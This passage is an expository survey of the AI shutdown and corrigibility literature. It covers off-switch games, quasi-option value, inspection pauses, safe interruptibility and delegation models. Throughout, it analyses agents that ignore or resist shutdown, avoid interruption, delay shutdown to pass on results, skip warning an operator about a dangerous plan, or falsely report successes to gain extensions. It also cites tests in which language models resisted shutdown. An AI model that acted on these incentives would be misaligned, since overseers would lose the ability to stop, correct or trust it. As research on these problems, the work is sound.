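Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the initial period, the human repeatedly orders the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. Afterwards it repeatedly takes the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever without detecting any fault in its model.

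These games show how an error can defeat a shutdown command, but not how often such errors would occur. Carey argues that such errors are realistic, because designers would need many approximations to build a robot that reasons about everything people might value, and would have to get all of them right. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the robot's prior and goal are mistaken. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to give it one.

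### When the agent knows something the human does not

An agent can have good reason not to wait for the human even if its goal is correct and she never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a game about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for deleting the files. Only the AI knows whether this is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

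| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system only fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the AI off. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she lets the AI go ahead. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

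The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human can use the same rule as before, but now her veto blocks only modern code on version 1.0, which would crash her computer. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. They still need her veto, because they would average at most 0.5 if the AI never waited.

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human's information makes the AI's redundant, there is a best plan in which the AI always waits for her. If instead the AI's information makes hers redundant, there is a best plan in which it never waits. The second case fits the two-state agent after its trial, when it knows whether the activity is good and the human has nothing to add on that question.

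One might expect an AI to wait more often if people were better informed. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three versions of the operating system and two new types of code, A and B:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait and for her to approve only version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run code A at once and wait only with code B. When it waits, she knows the code is B, so she can block it on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI waits half as often.

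Letting the AI send messages also has mixed effects. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one best plan has it always wait. In the first file game, this full communication would raise the payoff to 2, the highest possible. But if the AI has only a limited set of messages, adding one can make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single extra message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

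Some of these effects depend on the human drawing the right conclusion when the AI waits, so Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the waiting implies. Giving this human more information can still make the AI wait less, and can now also lower their shared payoff, which may give the AI a reason to keep her less informed. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a related failure in which a robot knows its plan is dangerous but doesn't ask because it expects the human to approve.

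Under the file game's payoffs, the AI is right to run legacy code without asking, and the human benefits. Garber and colleagues caution that such payoffs may not capture everything people want, in which case a plan that maximizes them could still be bad. Their results also assume a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and the researchers don't know how often similar cases arise in practice. Still, the examples show that giving people more information, or the AI less, won't necessarily make the AI defer more.

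### Obeying whatever the command reveals

An agent could also obey because it gives weight to obedience itself, regardless of what it learns from the command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models this by making the human's instruction part of what the robot has preferences about. If the robot values shutting down equally whether or not anyone has asked, it can't be both useful and easy to shut down. So its preference has to depend on the instruction. It should prefer being off if the human says "shut down" and staying on if she doesn't.

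This preference also has to be strong enough. Suppose the two-state agent gets a bonus for complying with a command, and only after someone gives one. With p = 0.9 and G = L = 1, the bonus has to exceed these amounts:

| What the agent learns from the command | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | 89.9 |
| The human always stops bad activities and 5% of good ones | 2.4 | 30.3 |

Evidence and obedience can therefore work together, since the agent needs a smaller bonus when the human is reliable. But any fixed bonus fails if the agent expects to gain enough by continuing. The paper's solution is lexical priority, under which the task matters only between options that follow the shutdown instruction equally well, just as a word's second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same. Nayebi's ranked objectives have a similar aim but use finite weights,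 so they need limits on the rewards.

If obeying shutdown commands had lexical priority, the clinic's assistant would obey a command given to save money as readily as one given to prevent harm, even after a trial had shown that its messages helped. But if the priority also covered commands not yet given, the assistant would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying them. Designers would have to limit the priority to commands already given and find another way to stop the assistant from preventing new ones.

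The paper also warns that a robot would find it hard to learn such a preference from examples of people's choices. Shutdown tests on language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues suggest that instructions don't yet have this kind of priority. Developers put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages. Yet most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

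## Pauses, inspections and who keeps what is learned

Besides leaving the assistant on or switching it off for good, the clinic's manager could stop it for a week, read the patients' complaints, and then decide whether to restart it. A pause only delays the assistant's chance to learn, which permanent shutdown would end. If the manager finds out during the pause whether the new messages help, the assistant may even achieve its own goal better than if it had kept running.

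### Choices nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher identified an additional loss from irreversible choices. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Clearing a forest destroys it and also removes the option of keeping it if people later learn that it is valuable. Economists call the value of being able to use such later knowledge the quasi-option value of waiting.

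The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example with two periods. Preserving a forest in both periods is worth 320 if it holds valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140. Clearing it at once is worth 200, which is more than the average of 190 from preserving it in both periods. But someone who waits to learn which case holds can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average.

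Permanent shutdown is also a choice that nobody can undo. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of merely being able to decide later. In the two-state example, with p = 0.3, G = L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the separation looks like this:

| What happens if the agent runs its activity for one more round | Value |
|---|---|
| The activity then continues for ever, good or bad | −4.0 |
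| The agent decides again after the round but has learned nothing | −0.4 |
| The agent decides again after the round and knows the truth | 2.3 |

Learning raises the value from −0.4 to 2.3. The difference of 2.7 is the quasi-option value, which equals the learning premium. Being able to decide again is worth another 3.6 even without learning. Immediate shutdown is 4 better than running the activity forever, but Traeger's rule requires it to be more than 2.7 + 3.6 = 6.3 better. The agent loses the 2.3 shortfall if people shut it down.

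In finance, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined a similar option value for postponing an investment. Traeger shows that the two values can differ, although Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from postponing, which is 2.3 in the example. At p = 0.05, the quasi-option value is still 0.45, but the net gain is zero because the agent does best to stop at once. So an agent may have something valuable to learn and still have no reason to avoid shutdown.

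Quasi-option value also counts against irreversible acts by the agent. Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a contract that permanently commits it to the new messages. At p = 0.8, the messages are worth 6 to the assistant under the contract, compared with 7.8 if it can drop them after a bad week. The assistant should therefore refuse the contract unless it brings other benefits worth more than 1.8.

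Disabling the off switch is also irreversible, but the assistant gives up little because it could still stop by itself. The people lose the option of stopping it if they later find that its goal is wrong. An agent that treats its goal as settled doesn't account for that loss.

### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. With dependent learning, only development produces the information, which strengthens the case for some development. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site off the California coast holds enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann think that independent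 learning is often more relevant to environmental decisions.

Whether a pause is useful depends on the same distinction. The manager can stop the assistant and still learn whether the new messages help if complaints already on file would show it. But if only next week's attendance would show it, she learns nothing by pausing. According to the OECD, there is no gain from delay when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

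How much someone must do to learn also matters. Suppose the assistant can learn just as much by sending the new messages to a tenth of the patients. At p = 0.3, the first round then loses only 0.04 on average, and the trial is worth 2.66, up from 2.3. But the smaller trial also makes the agent less willing to accept permanent shutdown. It now prefers a trial whenever p is above about 1 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a full trial. In practice, fewer patients would give noisier figures, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that the best policy depends on how quickly the returns from a larger trial diminish.

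### What a pause costs the agent

Let V be the value of continuing in the two-state example, and suppose it is positive. If people switch the agent off for k rounds and learn nothing, everything it expected to gain arrives k rounds later. It gets γ^k × V instead of V, so it loses a fraction 1 − γ^k of V.

The calculation changes if people find out the truth during the pause and restart the activity only if it is good. The pause is then worth γ^k × pG / (1 − γ). The agent prefers this inspection to continuing when

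(1 − p)L > pG × (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the expected loss from a bad trial, which the inspection avoids. The right side is the value of the good rounds that the agent expects to miss while it is off. With G = L = 1:

| Length of the pause in rounds | Loss at p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 if nobody learns anything | Value at p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 if people find the truth | Agent prefers the inspection below this p, γ = 0.9 | The same limit, γ = 0.99 |
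|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2.43 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No restart | 2.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Continuing is worth 2.3 at p = 0.3, so the agent prefers an inspection that lasts one or two rounds but not one that lasts five. It prefers a one-round inspection whenever (1 − p)L > pG, which is the same test an agent would use if it ignored the future. The learning premium drops out because a trial and a one-round inspection both reveal the truth after one round, so they differ only in what happens during that round.

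Short inspections are therefore most useful with patient agents. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent far less willing to accept permanent shutdown but no less willing to accept a one-round inspection. An agent that is 90 per cent confident would still rather continue, but it would lose only 0.8 from the inspection, compared with 8.9 from permanent shutdown.

The agent also has to believe that the inspection will work and that people will act on the result. Suppose people might not find the truth in one round, in which case they restart the agent with nothing learned. At p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the chance of finding it must be above 37 per cent for the agent to prefer the inspection. If people are sure to find the truth but might not restart a good activity, the chance of a restart must be above 85 per cent. A pause resembles the "wait" answer in Freedman and Gleave's game, but an agent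 that has seen several pauses become permanent has reason to treat the next one as a shutdown.

### A robot that lets the operator find out

In Tong's oversight game, "off" lasts one round, during which nobody observes anything. Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. It can go ahead or ask the operator, who can let it proceed or step in. Only the robot can tell, from its sensors, whether the shelf is sound, and only the operator knows how much she cares about speed and damage.

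The quick grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it is broken, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, she will let it proceed. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing else, so the robot goes ahead even though it knows the shelf is broken.

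Without a warning, she would step in only if she put the chance of a broken shelf above 430 / 1,270, or about 34 per cent. Below that level, she lets the robot carry on even when a stop would help and the robot knows its plan is bad. This avoidable harm disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only about broken shelves. Being asked then gives the operator enough reason to stop the robot, however sound she thought the shelf was. Asking is worthwhile for the robot if it puts the chance that the operator minds the damage above 12 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, the shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking.

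If they have no such understanding, the operator can still learn by watching what happens when the robot proceeds. In the example, one grasp is enough. Nine times out of ten, a broken shelf leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound one. Otherwise, the pick is normal but some instability follows. This is twice as likely with a broken shelf as with a sound one, so even this outcome raises her probability that the shelf is broken from 30 to 46 per cent. But learning this way costs 840 on average, and she could not have done it if she had switched the robot off.

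Learning takes longer when every outcome is possible with either kind of shelf. For such cases, Tong proves that the average number of grasps before the operator is ready to step in lies between D / η and (D + M) / η. D is the difference in log odds between her starting belief and the threshold. η is the average amount by which one grasp moves her log odds towards the truth, and M is the most that one grasp can move them. With the same starting belief and threshold, if the robot drops an item 20 per cent of the time from a broken shelf and 10 per cent of the time from a sound one, it will need between 4 and 20 grasps on average.

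The robot could also teach her that the shelf is broken by asking repeatedly. This is better than never asking, even if she responds one round late, as long as the chance that she minds the damage is above 12 per cent divided by γ (about 13 per cent at γ = 0.9). Tong doesn't compare this plan with letting her learn from accidents. The robot keeps asking about the same shelf and loses 100 every time. Once everyone knows that the shelf is broken, a permanent ban on using it would lead to a smaller loss, and it would have no quasi-option cost because nobody has anything left to learn.

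### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

An agent that is paused often can learn to avoid whatever leads to the pauses. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats preventing this as one part of making an agent corrigible. The standard formal treatment is Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

In an example from their proofs, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 can do a job with a reward of 0.9 per step or one with a reward of 1 per step. The better job regularly takes it to a place where people may interrupt it and force it to take an action with no reward. Without interruptions, the total discounted reward is 2 for the better job and 1.8 for the other. If people interrupt the agent on at least half of its visits, the better job's total is at most 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions as part of the task therefore chooses the worse job and never goes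 where people can interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy its designers chose, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches, in the long run, the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

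Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate of each action's long-run value in each situation. After an action, both move its estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times a value for the next situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there:

reward + γ × max Q(next situation, action).

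Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent takes next. If people force the agent to do something worthless, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led there. Q-learning does not, because it uses the value of the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

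The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions can prevent this exploration, so the button must sometimes fail, which is a serious drawback in an emergency switch. The chance that a press works can approach 1 only gradually. One schedule sets the chance of failure at step t to c / log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button fails 14 per cent of the time at step 1,000 and 7 per cent at step one million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less opportunity to explore. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) keeps the same requirement for groups of agents.

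Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealized agent able to learn any computable, deterministic environment can be safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. They are unsure whether designers can easily make every algorithm safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from the results of actions, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. It proposes a simple test in which stepping on a button disables the interruption. An agent indifferent to interruptions should leave the button alone.

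These results concern what an agent learns from interruptions, but an agent can learn its task correctly and still prefer to avoid shutdown. The two-state agent can compare being off with continuing without ever having been shut down. A Q-learning agent would make the same comparison if its designers made "off" a state in its environment with zero reward forever. Orseau and Armstrong's agent doesn't make this comparison, because it behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again and because an interruption takes control without requiring its cooperation.

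The proof also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent that is off for good cannot keep exploring. An agent that expects no interruptions will not prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night, which ought to put its work in order first. Like Hudson's transformed agent, their agent might begin a trial just before a shutdown that would make the result useless.

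### Learning that survives the agent

A trial can still be worthwhile when the agent will not be there to use the result. Suppose the two-state agent, at p = 0.3, knows that people will switch it off for good after one round. If it cares about patients no matter who helps them, the value of a trial depends on who keeps the result:

| After the agent's one-round trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|
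| People or a successor keep the result and continue a good activity | 2.3 |
| A successor repeats the trial because the result is lost | 1.67 |
| The result is lost and nobody tries again | −0.4 |

In the top row, the trial is worth as much as if the agent had stayed on. This gives the agent a reason to record its findings as it goes, and designers a reason to make recording easy. If the only copy of a result is inside the agent, it may have a reason to delay shutdown until it has passed the result on.

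Good records help most after a successful trial, when no command can change the agent's mind about its activity. If the agent expects everyone else to abandon the activity, it loses 10 by shutting down. If people have read the results and will take over one round later, it loses only 1. With an even chance that they believe the record and act on it, the expected loss is 5.5.

Sharing results can also discourage trials. In the economic models of experimentation that Horner and Skrzypacz survey, players affect one another mainly through the information they produce. Suppose two clinics each have an assistant that cares only about its own patients, and the new style works in both clinics or in neither. At p = 0.3, each assistant would rather wait for the other's results than risk a bad first round itself.

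Short-lived agents have even less reason to run trials. *Dynamic Delegation* models a long-lived principal who delegates work to a series of agents, each of which lasts one period. The principal wants more experimentation than the agents do because only she will be there to use the results. If the clinic replaced its assistant every week, and no assistant cared what happened after its week, each would value a trial at −0.4 and refuse to run it. None would resist being switched off before a trial, but the clinic would never learn whether the new messages help.

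### When the agent wants to experiment for longer

A manager may read an accurate record and still want to stop the trial, because her goals differ from the assistant's. The assistant might count only kept appointments, while she also counts the staff time the trial takes up. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies this conflict between a principal and an agent who values successes more than the principal does.

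In the simplest version, one success proves that the activity is good, as in Renault and colleagues' model. Each party's ideal is to continue until the probability that the activity is good falls to

r / (r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the discount rate, λ is the rate at which a good activity produces successes, and η is that party's net benefit from a good activity divided by the cost of running it. A higher η lowers the cutoff, so the agent wants to go on for longer. They would agree if they knew the truth.

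The agent also knows more at the start about the activity's prospects than the principal does. The principal can't rely on asking, because a pessimistic agent would gain by pretending to be more optimistic. Guo shows that, under the conditions of the model, her best contract lets the agent do as it likes until a deadline, when it must stop. Good news extends the deadline. The principal never has a reason to go back on this contract.

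Suppose time runs in weeks, r = 0.1, λ = 0.5, and η is 1 for the manager and 2 for the assistant. With no successes, a five-week deadline has these effects:

| Assistant's initial probability that the activity is good | When the manager would stop if she knew this | When the assistant would stop | When it stops under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3.6 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
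| 0.8 | 6.4 weeks | 7.7 weeks | 5.0 weeks |

Five weeks is only an illustration, since the best deadline depends on how likely each initial probability is. But the example matches Guo's finding that activities with poor prospects run longer than the principal would want, and the most promising ones stop sooner.

Guo's deadline is a shutdown command that the agent knows about in advance, and it affects only agents that still want to continue. The principal can enforce it, but people might not be able to enforce a deadline on an AI system that can interfere with its off switch. After five weeks without a success, the most optimistic assistant in the table still gives its activity a 25 per cent chance of being good. It would stop by itself only when that chance fell to 8 per cent. The manager would stop at 14 per cent, so she would also let it continue if she knew its beliefs and could trust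 them.

Extending the deadline after good news gives the agent less reason to resist, but only if people can check the news. In Guo's model, everyone sees each success. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, consider an agent that begins with no more information than the principal but learns in private and reports to her. If only the clinic's assistant saw the attendance figures, it could get an extension by reporting a success that never happened.
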